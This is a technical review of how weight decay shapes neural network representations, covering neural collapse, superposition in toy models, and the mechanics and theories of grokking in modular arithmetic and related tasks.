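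Which variables remain decodable after collapse depends on the labels. If each combination of color and position is its own class, both variables stay perfectly decodable. In regression, a collapsed layer keeps the information needed to predict the targets. One network in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* learned to predict four nearly identical measurements of the same program's running time, and its collapsed layers kept essentially one direction for all four.

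Researchers can look for lost variables in earlier layers, but some of these can collapse too. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports collapse in several upper layers, and Súkeník and colleagues' theory predicts that any fixed number of final layers collapses as the network gets deeper.

### How far trained networks collapse

In practice, collapse depends on the strength of weight decay. The same regression study trained a ResNet-18 to predict a car's speed and steering angle from driving simulator images, with λ set to 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 or 0.005. Only the network with λ = 0.005 collapsed in its upper layers. All four networks had low training and test errors, so you can't tell from a network's accuracy whether it has discarded other variables. In a second experiment, on synthetic data, λ = 0.001 produced collapsed layers but worse predictions. With an even stronger penalty, all the weights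 can shrink to zero, as in the two-layer network of Wang and colleagues.

These measurements show how much variance remains outside the target directions, but a probe may need very little variance. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ten classes were merged into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and a ResNet-18 was trained on the merged labels with λ = 0.0005. By the usual measures, the last layer collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster.

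Yang and colleagues then split each cluster in two with an algorithm that did not use the original labels, and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. After they matched the groups to the original classes, the probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

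A probe with no penalty on its weights can amplify such remnants, but a ridge penalty or noise could hide them.

Yang and colleagues varied λ from 0.00005 to 0.005 and found that the strength of the remnants depended on both weight decay and the learning rate. The remnants appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older architecture. They were also weaker for similar classes. A network trained on broad categories from CIFAR-100 separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Variables that change the image a lot therefore seem more likely to survive than subtle ones.

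Collapse on the training images also does not imply collapse on unusual inputs. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, trained a ResNet-18 with an L2 penalty to recognize eight types of blood cell. Distorting the test images in 11 ways, including blur, at five levels of severity reduced average accuracy from 97.8% to 57.9%. Just 11 directions accounted for 90% of the resulting change in the 512-dimensional last-layer representation. Despite the penalty, the layer was still sensitive to distortions that were irrelevant to the cell type.

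Networks trained in other ways may not collapse. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) trained a model to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. Differences within a species remained after extensive training, in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the text of the names, which places related species near each other instead of at equal angles. The theory of collapse also usually assumes balanced classes and more dimensions than classes.

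### Collapse and transfer to new tasks

If collapse removes variables other than the label, probes for new categories should do worse on more collapsed layers. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested this with networks trained on 100 classes of photographs. They split each network into an encoder, which a regularizer kept from collapsing, followed by a projector, whose fixed weights encouraged collapse. They trained probes on both parts for eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. The error rates are averages over the eight datasets.

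| Network | Encoder NC1 | Encoder probe error | Projector NC1 | Projector probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175 | 41.9% | 0.393 | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | 1.762 | 47.7% | 0.341 | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.769 | 52.6% | 2.748 | 63.5% |

The projector, which was the more collapsed layer, did worse than the encoder on the new datasets in all three networks, but better on the original 100 classes. In VGG17, for example, its error on the original classes was 12.6%, compared with 15.5% for the encoder.

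But the projector also comes later in the network, so collapse may not be the only reason for the difference. Comparisons between encoders and ordinary networks are less consistent. In VGG17, the ordinary network had an NC1 of 0.766 and a probe error of 49.5%, so the less collapsed encoder transferred better. In ViT-Tiny, the encoder's NC1 was more than twice the ordinary network's (5.769 against 2.467), yet their probe errors were almost identical (52.6% and 52.7%).

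Harun and colleagues' results link collapse to worse transfer, but they do not show that raising λ makes transfer worse, because weight decay was 0.05 throughout.

### Why rare features disappear first

Weight decay can also remove a variable that the network has to output. As an illustration, consider a network that stores a feature along a vector w and reads it back with the same vector. It recovers the feature multiplied by u, the squared length of w, so its error is proportional to (1 − u)². If the feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs, and γ is the strength of the penalty on squared weights, a simple version of the total cost is

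p(1 − u)² + γu, with u ≥ 0.

The minimum is at u = 1 − γ/(2p) if p is greater than γ/2, and at u = 0 otherwise.

| Frequency p | u at γ = 0.02 | u at γ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.02, the network keeps a feature present in 10% of the inputs but drops one present in 1%. A probe can still decode a feature at u = 0.5 by scaling up the weakened signal, but not at u = 0, where no signal remains.

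This example leaves out competition between features for space. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this competition with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The network compresses n features into a much smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstructs them. It can represent m features in orthogonal directions and drop the rest, or represent more than m features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

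Liu and colleagues trained such networks with 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions and values of λ from −1 to 1. A negative λ means weight growth, which pushes every feature's vector toward length 1. After training, most vectors had a length near 0 or 1, so the researchers counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½. With λ near −1, the networks represented nearly all features. With strong decay, they represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones.

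Liu and colleagues used a weight decay of λ = −1 in their main experiments to get nearly complete superposition, while λ = 0.1 already gave weak superposition. The networks came closest to representing exactly the m most frequent features without overlap at around λ = 0.5. Stronger decay removed even features that the networks still had room for.

### Fewer variables or more interference

Superposition lets a network keep rare features, but it makes features interfere with one another. Among 1,000 unit vectors in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of 0.095 or more in absolute value. When one feature is active, a probe for another typically picks up about a tenth of the active feature's strength.

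The effect on forward R² is larger than this suggests. If the features are uncorrelated, their R² values in an m-dimensional layer sum to at most m. When scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the features behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and a probe's R² is the squared length of a feature's projection onto the space of possible probe outputs. That space has at most m dimensions, apart from constants, so the squared lengths sum to at most m.

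With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, a network without superposition can give 100 features an R² of 1 and the other 900 an R² of 0. If a network represents all features equally, none can have an R² above 0.1. The total R² is at most 100 in both cases, so weight decay can concentrate this total on fewer features but doesn't increase it.

A rare feature can still be detectable when R² is low. In this toy model, an active feature has an average strength of 1, while the interference from another active feature is usually about 0.1, so a threshold between them separates most cases. The network removes small interference in a similar way, using a negative bias and a rectified linear unit at its output. This may be why Liu and colleagues found lower reconstruction errors with stronger superposition at the same number of dimensions.

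The parallelism score is 1 with or without stronger decay. The compression is linear, so a feature always shifts the representation by the same vector, whichever other features are active. Stronger decay does reduce the overlap between the directions of different features.

These values of λ do not carry over directly to language models. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so λ = 0.1 removed up to a thousandth of each weight per step, ten times as much as it would at a learning rate of 0.001. They also examined the output layers of four families of language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. Every token had a vector of nonzero length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions, so these models were in strong superposition without any weight growth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss may be responsible, or that the models have enough dimensions to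 keep the overlaps small.

They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but did not vary it there. Han and colleagues did, and found that stronger decay generally made probes for properties such as a text's topic more accurate. This fits the toy model if topic is a frequent feature, but probes for rare features could still become less accurate.

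## Why does weight decay favor generalizing circuits over memorizing ones?

A network can fit its training data by storing every example or by computing the rule behind them. With enough examples, the rule takes less weight, so weight decay favors it. Researchers study this mostly in small networks that do modular arithmetic, because these networks often store the examples first and switch to the rule much later. One explanation of the switch compares how much weight each method needs. Another starts from the small training error that weight decay leaves.

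### Grokking in modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. Each epoch (a pass through the training data) was a single step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, it rose to nearly 100%.

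*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delayed generalization. On a task that involved combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of training examples a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, stronger weight decay also made networks grok sooner. These networks did not grok without some regularization, although others have.

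The weights can keep changing at 100% training accuracy because the loss is still above zero. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the cross-entropy loss falls as the correct answer's logit rises further above the others. Weight decay opposes this because larger logits usually need larger weights.

### The Fourier circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit that their network used after grokking. It places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The circuit then works as follows:

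1. The embedding matrix maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
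   For a fixed c, this is a linear function of the two values from step 2.
4. The network adds up these cosines for several values of k. All of them equal 1 at the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest logit.

A single k would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would then score cos(2π/113) = 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network used five values of k, and the wrong answers' cosines largely cancel in the sum.

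The matrix from the 512 hidden units to the logits had a rank of almost exactly ten, matching the five cosines and five sines. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions of the hidden layer, the loss halved. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. The cosines and sines of the summed angle are therefore linearly decodable from the hidden layer, and the network uses the directions that encode them.

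The same circuit can be hard to recognize in a different task. Multiplication modulo a prime turns into addition if we write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base, because multiplying two powers adds their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication seems to use all frequencies when researchers look for waves in the numbers themselves, but that it uses only a few in terms of the exponents.

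To follow the circuit during training, Nanda and colleagues removed its five frequencies from the logits and measured how much the training loss rose. They distinguish three phases:

- **Memorization**, up to epoch 1,400. The network fits the training pairs without using these frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to epoch 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat, but removing the frequencies does more and more damage. The sum of squared weights falls.
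- **Cleanup**, up to epoch 14,000. The sum of squared weights drops sharply, and so does the test loss.

So the network had largely built the generalizing circuit before test accuracy jumped. Until the cleanup, what it had memorized still interfered with its answers to new pairs.

### Efficiency and dataset size

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay favors the generalizing circuit because it needs smaller weights for the same training loss. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, their logits add up, so training can keep the same total logit at a lower weight decay penalty by strengthening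 the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

Their toy model shows how far this goes. Let the generalizing circuit contribute a logit g and the memorizing circuit a logit m. The penalty is proportional to

P_G² g^(2/κ) + P_M² m^(2/κ),

where P_G and P_M are the norms that the circuits need for a logit of 1. The exponent comes from networks with κ layers, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. In the main simulation, κ = 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm (P_M = 2P_G). For a fixed total g + m, the penalty is then lowest at g = 8m, so the generalizing circuit provides eight ninths of the logit. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit provides all of it.

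For generalization to be delayed, the generalizing circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, so that the memorizing circuit dominates at first. When Varma and colleagues let both circuits learn equally fast in the simulation, test loss fell together with training loss. When they made the generalizing circuit slower to learn and less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell.

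Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, whereas a generalizing circuit already produces the correct output for it. Suppose that memorizing takes one weight of size s per example to produce a logit of s. For n examples, the sum of squared weights is ns². If the generalizing circuit's squared weights add up to 1,000s² regardless of n, the memorizing circuit has the smaller sum below 1,000 examples and the larger sum above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

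The strength of weight decay, λ, affects how large the logit s becomes, but s² appears in both sums and cancels out. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size does not depend on λ, as long as λ is positive. The cancellation assumes that both norms grow with the logit at the same rate. If one circuit used more layers than the other, the rates could differ and the critical size could shift with λ.

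Varma and colleagues tested the claim about dataset size on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that nearly all the logits came from the Fourier circuit. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when trained on more examples, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random initial weights, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

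### Reversing grokking

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network has grokked and training continues on a subset of its data below the critical size, memorizing now fits the data with a smaller weight norm. The network should therefore return to memorizing and lose its ability to answer new pairs. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It differs from ordinary forgetting because training adds no new examples, and the network already answers all the remaining ones correctly.

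Transformers were trained on all pairs and then on smaller and smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The curves for different values of the weight decay strength λ almost coincided, as predicted. Nine other tasks gave similar results, and in most of them the point where test accuracy fell did not depend on λ either.

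Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allows, but does not require, a network to end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with partial test accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. One network remained at about 55% for ten million epochs.

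These experiments also show that a task does not have a single critical size. A network reached about 70% test accuracy when it ungrokked on 800–1,000 pairs, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

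### The error that weight decay leaves

Circuit efficiency concerns which solution training should reach, but not how long it takes. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives the delay before generalization from the error that remains after a network has fitted its training data. The paper considers networks trained by plain gradient descent on a squared error with an L2 penalty of strength λ, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate.

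Let f be the network's outputs on all training examples, y the targets, and σ = f − y the remaining error. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the weights θ. The neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, describes how gradient descent changes the outputs. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and its eigenvalue Λ is the speed at which training corrects errors in that pattern. A small Λ means the network's current features represent the pattern weakly.

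If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rate −Jᵀσ − λ̃θ, where λ̃ is λ divided by the factor in front of the squared error. The error therefore changes at the rate −Kσ − λ̃Jθ. In a network with D layers of weights, rectified linear units and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^D. It follows that Jθ = Df = D(σ + y), so the error changes at the rate

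−(K + Dλ̃)σ − Dλ̃y.

If K stays fixed, the error settles where this rate is zero. For the pattern with eigenvalue Λⱼ, the remaining error is

σⱼ = −[Dλ̃ / (Λⱼ + Dλ̃)] yⱼ.

With Dλ̃ = 0.1, for example, the network misses 1% of a target component with Λ = 10, but 50% of one with Λ = 0.1 and 91% of one with Λ = 0.01. Relative errors are largest in the patterns the network represents most weakly. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the correct answer only needs to have the highest output.

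In lazy training, K would stay fixed, but in rich training, the remaining error can strengthen the weak features. For example, if an output f = uv is the product of two positive weights, its derivatives with respect to u and v are v and u, so Λ = u² + v². When the output is below its target, gradient descent increases both weights and therefore Λ.

Pracher and colleagues apply this to one target component y in a network with one hidden layer, where D = 2. They assume that the component barely interacts with others and that correcting its error strengthens the feature at a roughly constant rate m > 0. The error settles quickly to its value for the current Λ, and Λ then changes more slowly:

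dΛ/dt = 2λ̃ [ my / (Λ + 2λ̃) − Λ ].

The first term is the growth due to the remaining error, and the second is the shrinkage due to weight decay. Λ shrinks to zero if the pattern is absent from the target (y = 0) and approaches a positive value if the pattern is part of it. When λ̃ is small compared with Λ, doubling λ̃ doubles both the remaining error and the shrinkage, so Λ takes half as long to change. The delay in training steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

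*Omnigrok* (2022) had already predicted a delay proportional to 1/λ, based on the time weight decay takes to reduce the weight norm. In its experiments, networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than predicted, and very strong decay disrupted training. Linear models with fixed features can also have a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the timing alone does not show that the remaining error builds new features.

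Pracher and colleagues therefore also examined the kernel K itself. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the wave patterns of the Fourier solution became clearer in K between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. They also trained 40 pairs of networks, where both networks in a pair had the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra loss term that pulled its kernel toward that of another trained network. The networks with this term reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for those without it.

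So early changes to the kernel can speed up grokking. But the extra term gave the networks information about the task's structure, so the experiment does not show that the remaining error is what normally changes the kernel.

### A map of outcomes

The theory also predicts which combinations of η and λ lead to grokking within a limited number of steps. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 values of λ. Each network trained on 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 steps. The table gives their four categories, with one example of each. The last column is ηλ times the number of steps, which measures the total decay.

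| Outcome | Criterion | η | λ | Total decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Final accuracy above 90% in training but not in testing | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.7 |
| Grokking | Final accuracy above 90% in both | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 6.7 |
| Forgetting | Training accuracy above 90% at some point but not at the end | 1.43 | 0.0012 | 43 |
| Failing to fit | All other runs | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 131 |

Networks with a low learning rate and weak decay memorized. The boundary between memorizing and grokking was close to η = 0.00011/λ, which corresponds to a total decay of 2.6, enough to shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about 7% of its initial size. The grokking example in the table reached 90% test accuracy after 8,300 steps. If the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), the memorizing example would have needed about 81,000 steps to do the same, so it may have failed to grok only because training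 ended too early.

The theory predicts that when weight decay exceeds λ ≈ 0.0007, the features for the task settle at a level too low for generalization. Above λ ≈ 0.00084, the penalty also prevents the network from fitting the training data. The forgetting example reached 95% training accuracy before falling to 20%. The learning rate η has an upper limit because, if it is too large, each step overshoots and the network can't settle on a solution.

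The theory predicts the shapes of these boundaries but not their positions, which Pracher and colleagues fitted to the map. To match the boundary between memorizing and grokking, they had to multiply the predicted times by 25. In the fitted curve, Λ grows by only 0.03% before the network generalizes. They don't interpret this as a measurement of the real kernel, so the map is stronger evidence for the predicted dependence on η and λ than for the description of the features.

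A second map, of 1,890 small transformers, had a similar layout, even though the assumption about scaling the weights does not hold for attention and normalization layers. These transformers grokked at a total decay of about 1, compared with about 10 for the network of Nanda and colleagues. The tasks, optimizers and amounts of data differ, and the theory does not predict the constant.

### Weight decay regimes in transformers

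Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found a similar sequence with AdamW and the cross-entropy loss, which the derivation by Pracher and colleagues does not cover. The main experiments trained four-layer transformers on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Almost none grokked below λ ≈ 0.016, and nearly all did at λ = 0.1. When λ increased 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, the time to grok fell 13-fold, from 1,090 to 83 epochs, which is somewhat less than 1/λ scaling would give. At λ = 10, all attention heads had identical patterns and the networks failed to generalize.

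The lower threshold depends partly on training time. If weak decay only delays grokking, longer training should reduce the threshold. Verma used this reasoning to estimate the smallest λ that allows grokking within the available steps and got 0.012, inside the measured range of 0.011 to 0.020. But the estimate relied on a constant fitted to one training run, and it fell inside the range for only three of five runs. The threshold also varied with the type of network, from 0.014 for Mamba, a state-space model, to 0.037 for a recurrent network and 0.051 for a feed-forward one.

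Too much weight decay can also prevent learning. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best λ was 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW and 0.001 for a feed-forward network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The feed-forward network did not learn at all when λ was doubled to 0.002. The transformer's best λ was 5,000 times larger, but because the learning rates also differed, its decay per step, ηλ, was only about 170 times stronger.

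Four of the 20 networks that Verma trained for 20,000 epochs learned to generalize and then lost the ability, even though the training data did not change. All four had a weight decay coefficient λ of at least 0.5. In one long run at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46%. Circuit efficiency does not predict this loss, because the dataset stayed above the critical size. The spectral theory doesn't either, because it predicts that the features for the task settle at a stable level.

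### Where the accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, a network first fits the data with features that generalize poorly, and weight decay then drives the change to better ones. Both also imply that weaker decay can delay grokking without preventing it. Varma and colleagues predict the result of training to convergence, not after a fixed number of steps, so a critical dataset size that doesn't depend on λ is compatible with Verma's lower threshold.

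The spectral theory may explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, a question that Varma and colleagues leave open. The features this circuit needs may start with small eigenvalues and grow only through an error proportional to λ. However, the theory does not include a memorizing circuit. It relies on earlier work to identify the Fourier patterns as the important ones, and it assumes that generalization begins when they reach a certain strength. It also does not depend explicitly on dataset size, so it does not predict ungrokking.

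The two accounts may conflict when decay is strong. Between λ ≈ 0.0007 and 0.00084, the fitted spectral theory predicts that networks will fit the training data but never generalize, however long they train. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of decay should not affect the final result in this way. But the range is narrow, and 24,000 steps are too few to distinguish networks that never generalize from those that generalize slowly. Researchers could test whether the accounts conflict by varying λ and the dataset size together and training until the weights stop changing.

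Weight norm may also be too simple a measure. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a study by Golechha in which networks grokked outside the range of norms that *Omnigrok* associates with generalization. This is a problem for explanations based on the total norm, but less so for circuit efficiency, which compares the norms two circuits need to produce the same logit. However, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks face other constraints, such as interference between circuits.

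Neither account implies that a generalizing circuit must represent its variables linearly. The Fourier circuit does because its output weights have to read the cosine and sine of the summed angle from the hidden layer. If another circuit computed the same answers with a smaller weight norm, weight decay would favor it even if no linear probe could decode the cosine and sine.

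## Does grokking make latent variables linearly readable?

The late rise in test accuracy when a network groks is weak evidence that the variables behind the task have become linearly readable, unless researchers also measure the representation. In modular addition, part of the change in the representation comes before test accuracy rises. Linear models with fixed features also grok on the same time scale, although their representation never changes. Some networks grok without weight decay.

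### Circles instead of a number line

In a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 113 with the Fourier circuit, a linear probe can decode cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the hidden layer for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. For a single k, these two values place the 113 possible answers around a circle, usually in an order that has little to do with their size. For k = 10, the order begins 0, 34, 68, 102, 23.

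A probe for the answer as an ordinary number from 0 to 112 does badly on such a layer. If all answers are equally common, its R² from frequency k is

6 / [(113² − 1) sin²(πk/113)],

which is 0.61 for k = 1 but only 0.006 for k = 10. The contributions of different frequencies add up, so a layer that contains only k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 allows a total R² of 0.01. A researcher who probes for the number would conclude that the layer hardly represents it, whereas one who probes for the angles would decode them almost perfectly.

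Grokking can even make the number itself harder to decode linearly. Before training, the embedding gives each number a random vector. If the embedding has at least 113 dimensions, one for each number, these vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any function of the number. After training reduces the embedding to a few frequencies, most of these functions are no longer linearly decodable.

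The circle also shows that a layer can make the answer decodable without giving a and b their own directions. Suppose a changes from one fixed value to another. In a layer that adds a vector for a to a vector for b, this change shifts the representation in the same way for every b, so the parallelism score is 1. On the circle of answers, b rotates the shift by the angle wb. Averaged over all pairs of different values of b, the cosine similarity between the shifts is −1/112, which is nearly zero.

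### Within-class spread on handwritten digits

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) attributes late generalization to neural collapse, in which the representations of all examples of a class approach a single point. The argument starts from a bound on the test error. Suppose the representations of unseen images of one class have total variance v, and their mean lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary with another class. Then at most a fraction v/(v + m²) of these images can fall on the wrong side. With m = 0.3, reducing v from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 10%.

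They also bound the difference in spread between training and unseen images, which shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. They use the results of Jacot and colleagues to show that collapse takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so with weak weight decay it comes long after the network has fitted its training data.

In their main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network to recognize handwritten digits, starting with weights eight times their usual size, which is a known way to produce grokking. They used AdamW with several weight decay strengths λ and measured the variance of representations within classes, divided by the largest squared length of any representation. At every λ, this normalized variance fell as test accuracy rose, rather than when the network fitted the training data. Stronger decay made both changes happen earlier. At λ = 0.01, test accuracy had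 reached 88% by step 100,000.

If the spread shrinks on unseen images too, the digit becomes easier to read. But variables that differ within a class, such as handwriting slant, should become harder to read for the same reason. Sakamoto and Sato did not probe for such variables.

The matching timing also does not show that collapse causes generalization. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) uses grokking to separate possible causes of generalization from side effects, by tracking when each property appears. It concludes that generalization requires flatness, which roughly means that small changes to the weights barely change the loss, but does not require collapse.

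### Gradual changes behind a sudden jump

The representation may also start to change long before test accuracy does. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learned to classify images. The networks' neural tangent kernel had moved well away from its initial state before test accuracy rose, so they were already in the rich training regime.

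In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found that the kernel's main features did not generalize while the network was overfitting, and lined up only later with the inputs that determine the answer.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes per dimension that a linear readout can separate. Capacity rose sharply at the same time as test accuracy. It did not rise sharply in networks that generalized without a delay.

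In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual change. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown bits out of 40. They then analyzed the last hidden layer separately from the readout.

The paper's main measure was the critical dimension, which is roughly how many random directions the representation must be projected onto for a linear map to separate the classes half the time. A low critical dimension means that many directions are good enough, while a probe needs only one.

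The critical dimension fell throughout training. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training examples and 5–50% of the fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise, so the representation was improving while test accuracy was still flat.

The disagreement with Zheng and colleagues may come partly from the choice of scale, because capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. If the critical dimension falls steadily from 40 to 30, 20 and 10, capacity rises from 0.05 to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20, so a steady fall in critical dimension looks like an accelerating rise in capacity. The tasks also differ, which may explain some of the disagreement.

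Chou and colleagues suggest that the readout explains why test accuracy doesn't improve along with the representation. They measured how well the similarities between representations matched the labels, since a better match lets a readout learn faster. In most cases, after the network fitted its training data but before it began to generalize, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples. The readout was therefore learning mainly from structure that the test examples did not yet share.

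Pracher and colleagues give another reason why a gradual change can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. A network's answer to a new input becomes correct only when the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong one. If many inputs reach this point at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the features have grown smoothly.

Chou and colleagues also examined grokking on handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, newly fitted probes became less accurate and the critical dimension increased, so training at first made the representation worse. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the representation did not worsen and test accuracy rose without a delay. Sakamoto and Sato used a similar setup in their main experiment, so the late contraction they saw may partly have reversed damage caused by the large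 initial weights. This objection may not apply to the convolutional networks and transformers they also tested.

### Reading a variable that the network was not trained to report

Most of these measurements concern the label, but Chou and colleagues also tested a variable that the networks never had to output. They froze networks trained to compute (a + b) mod 113 and fitted linear probes to predict (a − b) mod 113. Late in training, the probes were more accurate on held-out pairs for networks that had grokked than for networks that had generalized without a delay. The same was true for a related task with permutations.

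They leave the reason open, but the Fourier circuit suggests one. The cosine of the difference is

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the circuit already needs both of these products to compute the cosine of the sum. If hidden units represent the products separately, a probe can combine them in the other way.

In modular addition, λ was 1 for both groups, so the comparison does not show that weight decay made the difference readable. The fully connected networks that grokked also trained for twice as many epochs on fewer pairs, and started with much larger output weights.

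The probes themselves were trained using AdamW with λ = 1, which Chou and colleagues describe as strong weight decay. But at a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone shrinks a weight by only 18% over 200 steps. The short training probably constrained the probes more than the decay did.

### Grokking with fixed features

A model can grok even if its representation cannot change. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct output is x₁, and the only training input is (1, 0). The weights start at (0, 3). Gradient descent soon brings w₁ close to 1, which fits the training data. The weight w₂ receives no gradient, because x₂ is zero in training, so only weight decay reduces it. On the new input (1, 1), the model's error after t steps is about

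3(1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

With ηλ = 0.001, the error takes about 3,400 steps to fall to 0.1.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking also happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, when there are many more features than training examples. The weights have one part that affects the training outputs and another that doesn't. Gradient descent quickly corrects the first part. Only the L2 penalty changes the second, shrinking it from its random initial values by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. Until the second part is small, it spoils the predictions on new inputs.

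One of the paper's experiments used 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. With these values, the paper's bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000 steps. Halving λ doubles the 12,000-step bound and leaves the 1,500-step bound unchanged.

Xu and colleagues also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units, freezing the hidden weights at random values and training only the output weights. The network still grokked, with a longer delay when weight decay was weaker, by learning to read out features that were present from the start. Its hidden representation never changed, so a newly fitted probe would have had the same accuracy at every step.

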